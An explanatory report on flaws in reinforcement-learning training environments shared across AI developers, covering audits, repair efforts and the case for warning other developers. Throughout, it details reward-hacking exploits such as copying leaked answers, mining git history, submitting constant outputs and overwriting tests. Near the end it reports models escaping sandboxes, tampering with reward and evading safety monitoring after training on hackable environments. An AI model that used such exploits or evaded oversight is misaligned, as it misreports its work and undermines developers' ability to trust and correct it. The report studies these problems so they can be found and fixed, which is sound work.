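# Sharing exploitable flaws in reinforcement-learning environments between AI developers and vendors

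## Training environments and the companies that build and buy them

AI developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task in a simulated setting, called an environment, a program scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers buy many of these environments from outside companies, and more than one developer may train on the same product. Suppose a vendor sells three developers a copy of a spreadsheet program with a few hundred office tasks. One task asks the model to enter the northern region's total revenue in a certain cell. Because the vendor's programmers forgot to remove a debugging aid, entering a wrong figure produces an error message that contains the correct one. A model can enter any number, copy the figure from the message and get full marks without adding anything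 up. One of the developers notices and can fix its own copy in an afternoon, but the other two go on training with the flaw. The developer that found it may not know who they are, or may have signed a contract that forbids it to discuss the product. Sharing environment flaws means warning the vendor and the other two developers, and the industry has no established way to do this.

The environment is the simulated setting in which the model acts, here the spreadsheet program and its files. A task is one goal within the environment and consists of an instruction and a grader. The grader scores the model's attempt, which determines the reward. It is often a short program that compares a cell with a stored answer, and sometimes a second language model with a marking scheme. The harness is the shared software that runs a model inside many different environments. *RL Environments and RL for Science*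 (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes tooling from a company called HUD that does part of the harness's work. It wraps an ordinary program in a container, translates the model's clicks and keystrokes into actions on that program, returns the result and records every step.

Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing the work the task's author intended. An environment flaw is a defect in the task, the grader or the surrounding software that lets reward hacking succeed, such as an error message that reveals the right number when a model enters a wrong one. The exploit is entering a wrong number to see the right one.

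People in the industry use "environment" and "task" loosely. Barber and Denain gathered answers for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, from 18 people at environment start-ups, leading developers and newer, smaller ones, nine in calls and nine in writing. They found the line between the two terms fuzzy, partly because the number of tasks per environment differs by field. One simulated spreadsheet or website can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds only one because a code repository is easy to set up. A defect in a spreadsheet program's error messages can therefore spoil hundreds of tasks, while a defect in a repository may spoil only one.

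### One training step

In a common type of algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, the grader scores each of them, and the algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group. The result of the comparison is the attempt's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the advantage's size.

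A model that cannot yet do the sum might make 16 attempts at the revenue task. In 15 of them it enters a wrong figure, and the grader gives 0. In the sixteenth it copies the figure from the error message and scores 1. The mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.0625 × 0.9375, about 0.242. The copying attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242, or about +3.87. Each of the others gets (0 − 0.0625) / 0.242, or about −0.26. The update strongly reinforces the cheating attempt and no other, because the calculation ignores how the model reached the figure.

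As later steps make copying more common, the numbers shift, assuming that every attempt without copying still fails:

| Attempts out of 16 that copy the answer | Advantage of each copying attempt | Advantage of each other attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none left |

By the fourth row, the strong pressure falls on the only attempt that did not copy. In the last row, every attempt gets the same score, so the model learns nothing more from the task and keeps copying. If one attempt had solved the sum honestly and another had copied, both would have received +2.65. But copying works every time the model tries it, while honest arithmetic sometimes fails, so copying should become more common over many steps.

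Training with larger groups is more likely to find a rare exploit and reinforce it strongly. If a model stumbles on the leak in one attempt out of a hundred, a group of 16 has about a 15% chance of including at least one such attempt, and a group of 128 has about a 72% chance. A lone success among 128 also receives an advantage of about +11.3. Kourabi and Patel note that developers tend to use more attempts on harder tasks. On those tasks, the group is least likely to also contain an honest success.

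The problem is also hard to spot from scores alone. Several people who spoke to Barber and Denain wanted a task to have a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, because a task that the model never solves gives no signal and may be impossible. One suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. The leaking spreadsheet task starts at 6%, so by these rules it looks like a well-chosen hard task. The rate then climbs as the model uses the exploit in more attempts, and the developer drops the task, believing the model has learned it.

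### Where environments come from

Developers build some environments themselves. This avoids paying the vendor's margin and keeps training priorities confidential, and in fields such as AI research the developer's own staff are the experts. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing". Google has a particular advantage because it already owns real spreadsheet, document and map software and does not need to imitate it. Some buyers split the work with vendors, using their own environments and asking only for tasks, marking schemes and reward functions built to their specification, according to seanzcai in *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic requires its vendors to build on particular sandbox frameworks in most domains.

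Specialist start-ups are the most visible suppliers. In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 of them, almost all at an early stage with fewer than 20 employees. Some copy websites, some copy workplace software such as Slack or Salesforce, and others, like Mechanize, concentrate on software engineering. Established data suppliers such as Mercor, Surge, Turing and Handshake, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments too. In 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, a Chinese-language interview from October 2026, a researcher at Scale AI, another such company, says that Mercor and Handshake started in recruitment, Scale started in crowdsourced labelling, and some newer entrants are businesses from other fields that found they could sell their data. The researcher says an environment delivery includes the goal, the tools, the sandbox in which the model's actions run,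 and a method of checking the result. Some buyers want purely programmatic checks and others want marking schemes as well, so two developers could own the same simulated spreadsheet with different graders.

Companies that make ordinary software are natural partners for AI developers because they know their own products' unusual behavior. Barber and Denain point to Anthropic's work with the biology software company Benchling and OpenAI's work with Shopify and Stripe, though they could only presume that these partners help make environments or tasks.

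The remaining source of environments is public material. Prime Intellect runs an open Environments Hub and has paid bounties for contributions. Developers also make coding tasks out of GitHub, the site where programmers publish and revise code. The pipeline behind SWE-rebench, a public collection that Kourabi and Patel use as an example, starts from 450,000 proposed code changes. It keeps those with suitable tests, has a language model write the installation instructions, and runs the tests before and after the known fix, which leaves 21,336 tasks. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. Two developers who use the same repositories can end up with the same faulty task even if neither bought it.

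### Prices and what buyers ask for

The people Epoch AI interviewed mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, though in rare cases an especially complex software engineering task costs $20,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds, according to Kourabi and Patel. A faithful replica of a complicated product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. Barber and Denain compare these prices with Mechanize's estimate that a developer spends around $2,400 on computing for each task during training. On those figures, a bad task usually wastes more money on computing than it cost to buy.

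The interviewees consistently ranked robustness to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. "Soundness matters most: high reward must mean the task was actually solved," one of them said. They gave mundane examples, such as a model searching for a published solution or finding the fix in a repository's later history. Graders are rarely sound on the first try, and a founder described "many many iterations" of checking. The interviewees also said that the hard part of growing was maintaining quality, since experts are easier to find than to supervise. One researcher complained about the many useless website copies that vendors had carelessly made with AI help. Although buyers insist on soundness, audits of widely used task collections still find defective tasks.

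### How many developers share an environment

A vendor can sell an environment exclusively to one developer or non-exclusively to several. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much. That ratio gives a rough idea of how many developers might share a flaw. If extra copies cost almost nothing to supply, an exclusive deal earns the vendor about as much as non-exclusive sales to four or five developers. If serving each buyer costs a fifth of the non-exclusive price, the break-even point rises to between about five and six.

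This inference from prices is loose. A vendor that accepts the exclusive price presumably expects no more sales than the break-even number, but it may expect far fewer. The developer may be paying partly to keep the product from its rivals, which is worth something to it however many other buyers exist. The usual number of buyers is probably lower than the break-even number. According to Kourabi and Patel, most start-ups keep their environments closed, sell them under exclusive contracts and concentrate on one to three customers at most. Three buyers for the invented spreadsheet is therefore plausible but at the top of that range, and many commercial environments have probably had only one buyer.

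An exclusive contract does not guarantee that only one developer's environment has the flaw, though. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites an investigation by the newsletter ChinaTalk, according to which vendors may adapt or reuse environments. Forbes has also described standardised datasets that vendors can offer to multiple buyers. If the spreadsheet vendor rebuilt its program for a fourth developer under an exclusive contract and kept the old error-handling code, the new version would have the same leak.

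By late 2026 there were signs that more AI developers were using the same vendors. Halluminate, a nine-person company that builds environments for financial work, has four of the top five closed-model developers in the US as paying customers, according to its chief executive (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). They may not all have bought the same environment, but four is more customers than Kourabi and Patel thought typical in January. Halluminate's annualised revenue was in the mid-eight figures. Scale AI wrote in February that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved reinforcement-learning environments. Vendors also raised more money. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million, with insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the backers (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*), and Plato, which simulates whole jobs, raised $16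 million in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

The larger companies have grown faster still. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, according to The Information, as cited in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though the total covers expert-written data and evaluation as well as environments. In July it bought Deeptune, which had recreated hundreds of business applications and already supplied leading developers. Mercor's experts write the tasks and the checks, and Deeptune supplies the software in which the tasks run, according to *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026). Mercor had been a Deeptune customer before the purchase. A defect in a Deeptune application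 could therefore reach a developer through Mercor's tasks, and the developer might not know who wrote the faulty part.

It is hard to say how concentrated the market has become. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) cites "one industry count" in which four US companies hold more than 75% of the market, but does not name the count. The article argues for restricting those companies' sales to China. Concentration among vendors would make shared flaws more likely but leave fewer companies to warn.

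Some of the buyers are Chinese. The six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, according to an estimate in Forbes relayed by EconoTimes, though neither publication gives a separate figure for environments. ChinaTalk reported that data it had reviewed indicated that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reports that Mercor's chief executive confirmed the company has Chinese customers and put them at under 1% of revenue. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open an office in Asia next year to find more clients there. China also has a growing supply of its own. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on that market, contains second-hand accounts of companies buying exclusive rights to data. It also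 describes developers that have started to measure what each purchase adds to a model and to blacklist suppliers whose data is messy.

A shared environment can also stay in use for a long time. Kourabi and Patel write that developers buy website copies once, reuse them for later models, and feed the records of earlier attempts back into other stages of training. In the spreadsheet case, those records would include the attempts that copied the answer from the error message, and repairing the program would not remove them. Halluminate's chief executive, however, estimates that the complexity of its environments must roughly double every six to eight months to keep challenging the best models, which suggests that a given version soon loses its value for training.

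## What makes an environment exploitable, and how often audits find it

An environment has a flaw if the tools and access it gives the model make reward hacking possible. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same test, calling a grader hackable if an agent can reach the target reward without satisfying the instruction. The spreadsheet with the revealing error message therefore already had a flaw when the vendor delivered it, before any model had entered a wrong figure. This is true whether or not the model that eventually copies the figure has any notion of cheating.

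A broken task has the opposite defect. It gives correct work a low score or is impossible to complete. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training a language model in 147 environments at the company General Reasoning. The team found coding tasks with blank problem statements in R2E-Gym, a public collection, and 982 tasks in another collection that lacked a program they needed. Such tasks waste computation, but they don't reward cheating. Researchers sometimes confuse the two defects. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites an OpenAI audit in which at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rejected correct solutions. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites what seems to be the same audit as evidence that incorrect solutions could pass. A task can also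 have both defects. If the spreadsheet's stored total were wrong and the error message still displayed it, a model that did the sum correctly would score 0 and one that copied the displayed total would score 1.

A vague instruction leaves the intent of the task's author unclear. Suppose the spreadsheet has one revenue column before refunds and another after them. A model that picks the wrong column has misunderstood the instruction, and nobody can say whether a grader that accepts both figures is too lenient until the author clarifies the intent. Rajan found 15 cases in which a model's code differed from the reference solution but followed the written problem more closely.

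A security vulnerability lets someone read, change or disable something they have no permission to touch. The spreadsheet's error message gives no such access, and it is harmful only because a training algorithm uses the score. Conversely, an attack on the sandbox may earn no reward. Zarov and colleagues saw agents probe the platform in 25 environments, for example by killing the program that ran their commands, and this only ended the agents' own sessions.

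### Hard cases

Weak tests are difficult to classify because every finite set of tests accepts some wrong program. Each SWE-bench Verified task consists of a real bug report, a set of tests, and a reference patch, the code change the project's programmers made to fix the bug. Rajan counts a patch as an exploit if it passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference. Under this rule, 11 of 49 tasks were hackable. The count falls to 8 if a human reader must recognise the patch as a hack, and to 4 if the difference must appear on an input that the bug report describes. The last rule fits the definition best, since a patch that differs only on inputs nobody mentioned may be a legitimate alternative. Tests that accept an honest but incomplete fix are still flawed, because training reinforces the incomplete fix as strongly as a complete one.

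A leaked answer that no model has used is still a flaw, but how soon it matters depends on the model. When Rajan switched from Claude Sonnet 4 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and kept the attack instructions the same, the number of hackable tasks rose from 11 to 28 or 29. Models also differ in how readily they use the flaws they can find. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers fine-tuned two open models on examples of exploits and then tested them on 13 new types. Both found about 35% when told to look. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat. One developer's model may therefore never use a flaw that another's uses all the time,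 and the first developer would have little reason to notice it.

A harness defect can be both an environment flaw and a security hole. Wang and colleagues report that SWE-bench runs its tests in a container that still holds files the model created. The testing software automatically loads one type of file, which can rewrite every result as a pass. Only the score is at risk if the container holds nothing else of value, but the same weakness would also be a security problem if the model's code could run on a server that has network access and stores the answers for other sessions. Zarov and colleagues rejected a design that would have built and graded submissions on such a server. Someone who finds a defect like this may have to report it both to the people who train on the environment and to the people who secure the server.

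### How far a flaw reaches

Wang and colleagues found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, most of which affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark. The number of tasks a flaw affects determines which developers need a warning. If one coding task includes the finished fix among its files, only developers who have that task need the warning.

A flaw in a grader can affect every task it scores. In a chemistry environment that Zarov and colleagues audited, the model had to name the ingredients for a target molecule, and the grader gave credit for similarity to the true ingredients. Because a molecule resembles its own ingredients, submitting the target itself scored 0.67, while wrong answers from genuine attempts averaged between 0.37 and 0.59. Everyone who uses that grader needs to know about the flaw, but a developer that bought the same simulated software with a different grader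 may be unaffected.

Flaws in shared software affect more than one environment. An earlier version of the toolkit underlying the Avalon-M1 environments regraded repeat submissions, and 48 environment repositories had to adopt a new release that stopped this. A warning about such a defect has to reach every user of the toolkit, including developers who never bought the environment where someone first noticed it.

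Some flaws recur in environments that share no code. Different teams built the public coding collections SWE-Gym, OpenSWE and SWE-smith, and in all three a model could get the solution through version control, the software that records changes to code. No single maintainer can fix this flaw everywhere. Anyone who turns code repositories into tasks could have made the same mistake, and a general description of it would help them more than a list of affected tasks.

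### How models get credit they have not earned

Leaked answers reach the model without it searching for them, usually through feedback, error messages or data attached to a tool's result. SWE-rebench V2, a successor to the public collection described earlier, listed every hidden test by name after a failed submission and showed whether each one had passed. Zarov and colleagues changed such messages to report only correctness, scores and counts.

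Exploiting a recoverable solution takes a little more work. When a task's builder copies a repository with its full history, the copy includes the later change that fixed the bug, and the model can look it up. SWE-Gym and OpenSWE had this problem. SWE-smith added each bug as an unrecorded change on top of working code, so a model could undo it with one command. Models with internet access can also look up answers online. According to NIST, the US standards agency, Scale AI caught models doing this on benchmarks. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered the models' performance by about 15%. A model may also remember the outcome from its earlier training on text. In a cricket-betting environment, Zarov and colleagues found that the model's bets won 61.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a well-calibrated market. They suspect it remembered match results, which is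 harder to fix than a leak in the software.

Other graders accept wrong work because they check only a sign of success. Zeng and colleagues describe a task that required a system service to wait for a disk. The agent wrote the required setting as a comment, which has no effect, but the grader accepted it because it searched only for the text. One patch that Rajan examined made an exception for the exact input the test used. In an Avalon-M1 task, the model had to write a database server from scratch in Rust, but it submitted a Rust program that only started a server written in Python. A sandbox should have blocked this, but it had silently failed to start.

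Constant answers score well when most cases share the same expected result. In a graphics task from the Avalon-M1 audit, 93% of the visible cases in one group expected the program to report failure. A program that always reported failure got about 80% of each of the top three scores this way. Those scores were between 0.71 and 0.76, and the best honest program scored 0.37. One remedy is to score how well a program tells valid inputs from invalid ones, using a statistic called Youden's J:

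J = share of valid inputs accepted + share of invalid inputs rejected − 1

One scoring rule adds the share of valid cases a program accepts to the share of invalid cases it rejects, then subtracts 1. A perfect program scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A program that rejects everything scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, whatever the mix of valid and invalid cases, and one that guesses by coin flip scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. Multiplying the two shares instead still gives 0 for a constant answer, but it gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a coin flip. A cryptography environment used the multiplying rule, and Zarov and colleagues calculated that a coin-flipping program would have scored about 12,200, eight times as much as a partial but genuine implementation.

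### What the Avalon-M1 team found during training

Zarov and colleagues audited their environments before training and then kept checking what the model did in them. Every one to three days, they took between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions and recorded each one's tool results, rewards and errors. They searched for suspicious actions, such as reading the grader's files or downloading from code-hosting sites. They also looked for many sessions with identical scores, which usually means that the environment rewards a constant answer. For the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment, they rebuilt the submitted work to see what it did. They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it.

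Over the whole run they merged 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. The categories that concern undeserved reward overlap, because one repository could need several kinds of fix:

| Flaw | Repositories with at least one fix |
|---|---|
| Feedback, attached data or errors contain reference material | 60 |
| A constant answer earns much of the score | 16 |
| The model hands the work to an existing program or library | 15 |
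| The model can recover the solution from files, history or the network, or alter what the grader trusts | 14 |
| The reward rule favours the wrong behaviour | 11 |
| The model stores a table of expected outputs | 2 |

Many of the other fixes had nothing to do with cheating. In 49 repositories the team repaired failures that killed sessions, and in 34 it dealt with misgraded or broken tasks. If each of the 147 environments had one repository, about 41% leaked reference material and 78% needed some repair. In some of the environments with leaks, the model may never have used the leaked material.

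This audit is the best available evidence of which flaws training reveals. Most of the other audits told models to cheat or examined benchmarks, but in this one the only pressure to cheat came from the reward. The model's attempts exposed many kinds of flaw that the earlier code review had missed. Some of the 147 environments also appear not to be openly published. However, one company selected them all, and the model worked in teams of up to nine agents, which may find more exploits than a single agent would.

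### How often other audits find flaws

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a benchmark of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Its makers spent an average of three hours of human review on each task and had an agent try to cheat. Three later audits still found flaws, though the number varied widely between audits.

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to find weaknesses in a benchmark's code and write an exploit. The exploit may use only actions available to a model in a normal run. BenchJack's exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, without solving a single task. Usually one large design defect was enough, such as running the model and the grader in the same place.

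Zeng and colleagues ran a broader audit but did not let the attacking models see the graders' code. They took 1,860 tasks from five terminal benchmarks and told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to look for ways to pass without solving the task. The models passed 4,848 times, and a language model judged 3,632 of those passes (about 75%) to be hacks. Researchers checked by hand the first 49 environments with a confirmed hack and found no false alarms. In total, 409 environments (22%) were hackable. Terminal Wrench, a dataset that several of the same researchers released earlier, also contains 3,632 exploit attempts but lists 331 hackable environments, which would make the share about 18%.

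In a third audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.5 read each task's instruction, files, reference solution and tests, and rated the tests from 1 to 5 without attempting any attacks. It gave 15 tasks a rating of 3 or lower. A human reviewer agreed about ten of them, judged two to be false alarms and lacked the expertise to assess the other three. In the lowest-rated task, the model had to recover lost changes to a website and merge them, but the finished files were already in a folder it could read. The grader compared only the files' contents and did not check that a merge had happened.

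Rajan's audit, first published in June 2026 and revised in November, also covers collections that developers train on. For SWE-bench Verified, the attacking model was given the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, and had to write a wrong patch that passed the tests. The first version reported that 14 of 49 tasks (28.6%) were hackable. A later comparison with the reference patches showed that three of the 14 "exploits" were correct fixes, which left 11.

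The same audit gives the only rates of wrong fixes among solutions already used for training. SWE-smith published 5,016 successful attempts that had been used to fine-tune a model, all of which had passed their tests. Rajan took one attempt for each of 873 tasks, leaving out patches identical to the reference, and ran each alongside the correct fix. In 169 of them (19.4%), the two gave different answers on a case that the bug report described. No person labelled these cases, but a language model judged 60 of them to be wrong fixes and most of the rest harmless. After a second model's review, the share of the 873 attempts judged wrong was 6.4% if both reviews had to call a fix wrong and 10.5% if one was enough.

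| What the auditors examined | Method | Flawed or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 89 tasks | Agent with access to the benchmark's code writes an exploit | Nearly all tasks |
| The same 89 tasks | Three models told to cheat without seeing the graders | 47 tasks (53%) |
| The same 89 tasks | One model reads the tests and a person checks its low ratings | 10 to 13 tasks (11–15%) |
| SWE-bench Verified, 49 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4 told to write wrong patches that pass | 11 tasks (22%) |
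| The same 49 tasks | Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same instructions | 28 or 29 tasks (58%) |
| SWE-smith, 873 rewarded attempts | Comparison with the reference fix | 60 attempts (6.9%) |
| R2E-Gym, 485 rewarded attempts | The same comparison | 26 attempts (5.4%) |
| Open-SWE-Traces from NVIDIA, 384 rewarded attempts | A similar comparison with stricter review | 9 attempts (2.3%) |

Reported exploit rates for Terminal-Bench range from about 11% to nearly 100%, depending mainly on what the auditor could see and what counted as a flaw. A rate means little without knowing which model attacked the tasks and what access it had. These rates also do not predict how often a model cheats when nobody asks it to. Rajan hacked 9 of 112 tasks (8%) in DeepSWE 1.1, another coding benchmark, but could confirm only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 passing ones (0.9%) from five leading models.

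The 0.9% figure is disputed. Another research team's tool, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE. It writes new tests for requirements a patch might violate and keeps the ones the reference solution passes. Rajan counted an attempt only if it showed a difference on a stated requirement and several model reviews agreed, and calls the resulting count a lower bound. The two audits also used different models and attempts, so the true share could be anywhere between their figures.

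The low rates for rewarded attempts exclude those that copied a correct answer. A model that copies the official fix from a repository's history submits correct code, so comparing that code with the reference does not distinguish it from honest work. The copied figure in the spreadsheet example is also correct. Rajan's 2–7% therefore measures wrong work that passed, and the leaks that dominate the Avalon-M1 audit would add to that rate.

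Almost all of these collections are public. Commercial environments could be better, because buyers press vendors to make graders sound, or worse, because far fewer people inspect them. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, say that Chinese vendors supply domestic developers with unreliable environments. They report from conversations with employees that those developers assign too few people to the problem. But they give no rate for commercial environments, and they are seeking funding for their own auditing team.

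### The two counts for Xiaomi's MiMo tasks

Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2.6 models in September 2026 (TechNode, *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning*, 2026). CMLKevin and Sun write that two-thirds of the training environments Xiaomi published for v2.6 had leaks in their git logs, which record past changes to the code. Zarov and colleagues report a much lower figure for MiMo coding tasks. In 519 of 2,698 tasks (about 19%), the finished implementation was still on the repository's main branch, where the model could read it.

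The two counts may cover different releases. Zarov and colleagues do not name a MiMo version, though they published in November, after V2.6 came out. Even if both counts refer to the same 2,698 tasks, both could be right. Two-thirds would be about 1,800 tasks with some trace of later work in their logs, and 519 of those might have the whole implementation on the main branch. CMLKevin and Sun do not give a number of tasks or describe how anyone counted the leaks, so it is safer to use the 19% figure, which means about one task in five came with its own solution.

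### Whether repairs hold

When developers close one route to the answer, models often find another. After Zarov and colleagues removed the later history from OpenSWE's repositories, the model downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub in 24 of the 66 sessions in one audit. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others, and accounted for about 87% of the total reward. Alibaba's developers removed the links from each repository to its online original when training Qwen3-Coder-Next, but later in training the agents tried to restore them.

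The Avalon-M1 team saw a similar shift in a task to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The grader changed names and spacing in its test programs to stop models from storing the expected outputs. One agent stored them anyway, in a table that ignored names and spacing. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, against 289 for the best genuine compiler. When the team altered the programs more deeply, the table failed on 98.6% of them. Zarov and colleagues regard generating new test programs for each attempt as the only complete repair. They also blocked downloads of the official fix by putting network rules outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot change them.

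Wang and colleagues tested whether single repairs hold up against a new search for exploits. A coding agent patched each benchmark against a known exploit, and nearly all of the known exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack searched again, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four benchmarks. Those four already kept the model well separated from the grader. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of their tasks were hackable, and two of them had no hackable tasks. Where the model and the grader shared a process, patching the code did little because the flaw was in the design.

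Zeng and colleagues therefore began by moving the grader into a separate sandbox, which receives only the files the task asks for. Then one model searched for exploits and another wrote repairs, for up to 15 rounds. The attacking model could read the grader's code. Both roles went to GPT-5.6-Luna, a relatively weak model, and stronger models tested the result. These are the success rates per attempt for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks:

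| Type of attempt | Original | Separate grader | After all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with publicly documented exploits as hints | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with sight of the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Hardening works well against known exploits but much less well against an attacker that can study the grader. In one task, the attacking model found a new exploit after each repair. It first replaced the tests, then disabled a comparison function that the repaired tests relied on, then overwrote that function's replacement, and later made up answers for the test cases. Across three collections, Claude Opus 5 could exploit 295 tasks without hints before hardening. Afterward, 201 of them (68%) withstood three further attempts.

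Careless repairs can damage a task. When Zeng and colleagues made repairs without checking that honest solutions still passed, honest success fell from 91.2% to 71.2%. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block known exploits, and 65 of 105 rejected the correct fix. A second model judged that seven of eight hackable tasks had working repairs, but running the tests confirmed only one. A later version ran every new test on both the correct fix and the wrong one, and produced working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes that Rajan had by then confirmed in SWE-smith's data. Repairs by human engineers can also fail. Engineers spent 404 hours on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro and repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks, but Rajan could still hack 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

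Even a sound repair to an environment does not change the models already trained in it. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading models new coding problems in an environment that could not leak the answers. Nearly every model still tried to find them, mostly on the hardest problems. The models searched the repository's history, then its stored data, then the rest of the file system. Gui believes they learned this in training environments that did leak the answers.

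## The case for warning others

A developer that has repaired its own copy of a flawed environment gains little by telling anyone else. The argument that it should do so anyway has four premises:

1. Other developers train on the same flaw.
2. Training on the flaw does harm beyond a wasted task.
3. The other developers would not find it soon enough by themselves.
4. A warning leads to a repair that works.

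A rough estimate of what a warning achieves is:

training runs protected = other developers with the flaw × chance that each would miss it × chance that a warning produces a working repair

In the spreadsheet example, two other developers have the leaking error message. If each has a 50% chance of missing it, and a warning leads to a working repair 80% of the time, a warning protects 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8 training runs on average. At Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in computing per task, that saves about $1,900 if the leak spoils one task and about $576,000 if it spoils 300. The two probabilities are invented, but whatever their values, the savings grow in proportion to the number of tasks spoiled. Wasted computing alone can justify a warning about a flaw that affects many tasks. For a flaw in a single task, the case for warning depends on whether learning to cheat damages the model in other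 ways.

### Whether anyone else has the flaw

A flaw in an exclusive environment can be worth warning others about, even though the environment has no other buyers. The vendor may reuse the faulty component in another product, and other teams can make the same mistake independently.

One supplier can repeat the same error. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems without permission during cybersecurity exercises, all built by the same outside partner. Each time, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. These were evaluations, not training environments, and Anthropic does not report that other developers used them. Still, a warning to the supplier after the first incident, in January 2026, might have prevented the later ones.

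The case for warning others assumes that other developers use the same environment. That is a safe assumption for public collections and shared toolkits, since any developer can download them. When the environment is commercial, the finder usually can't tell whether other developers use it, because only the vendor knows who the customers are.

### What cheating in training does to a model

The mildest wider damage is that the model cheats more on other tasks. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers built a set of 8,993 tasks and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to cheat on those where cheating did only minor harm. On tasks where cheating would do more harm, the model's cheating rate rose from 28% to 78%. Fine-tuning on examples teaches cheating more directly than reinforcement learning does, because reinforcement learning only rewards exploits the model happens to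 try.

Some evidence also comes from reinforcement learning. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research on OpenAI's o3 model. The researchers taught the model what its users, developers and grader each preferred, then tested it where those preferences conflicted. The model favoured the grader's preferences, and did so more strongly the longer it had been trained.

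More worryingly, a model that learns to cheat may also become willing to do harm in situations unrelated to the original tasks, which researchers call emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They first gave a model knowledge of some exploits, either in its prompt or by training it on invented articles describing them. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production environments, where three exploits worked. Finally, they ran six tests for misconduct unrelated to those tasks.

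According to Rogero, learning to cheat drastically increased deception, interference with monitoring, and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human ratings removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. The invented articles that taught the model about the exploits did not raise its average misconduct score by themselves, which suggests that the cheating did. However, the researchers had planted that knowledge, and outsiders could not check whether the result depended on the model or the training environments because they have neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's environments.

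In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment closer to the situation of an unwarned developer. It trained a model the size of its Opus models on 80 production environments it knew were hackable. Anthropic considers this a plausible stand-in for a real training run without its usual work to prevent and detect cheating. In simulated tests, the resulting model left its sandbox, attacked other systems to get answers, tampered with its own reward and tried to avoid safety monitoring. Before this training, the same model never made unauthorised attacks.

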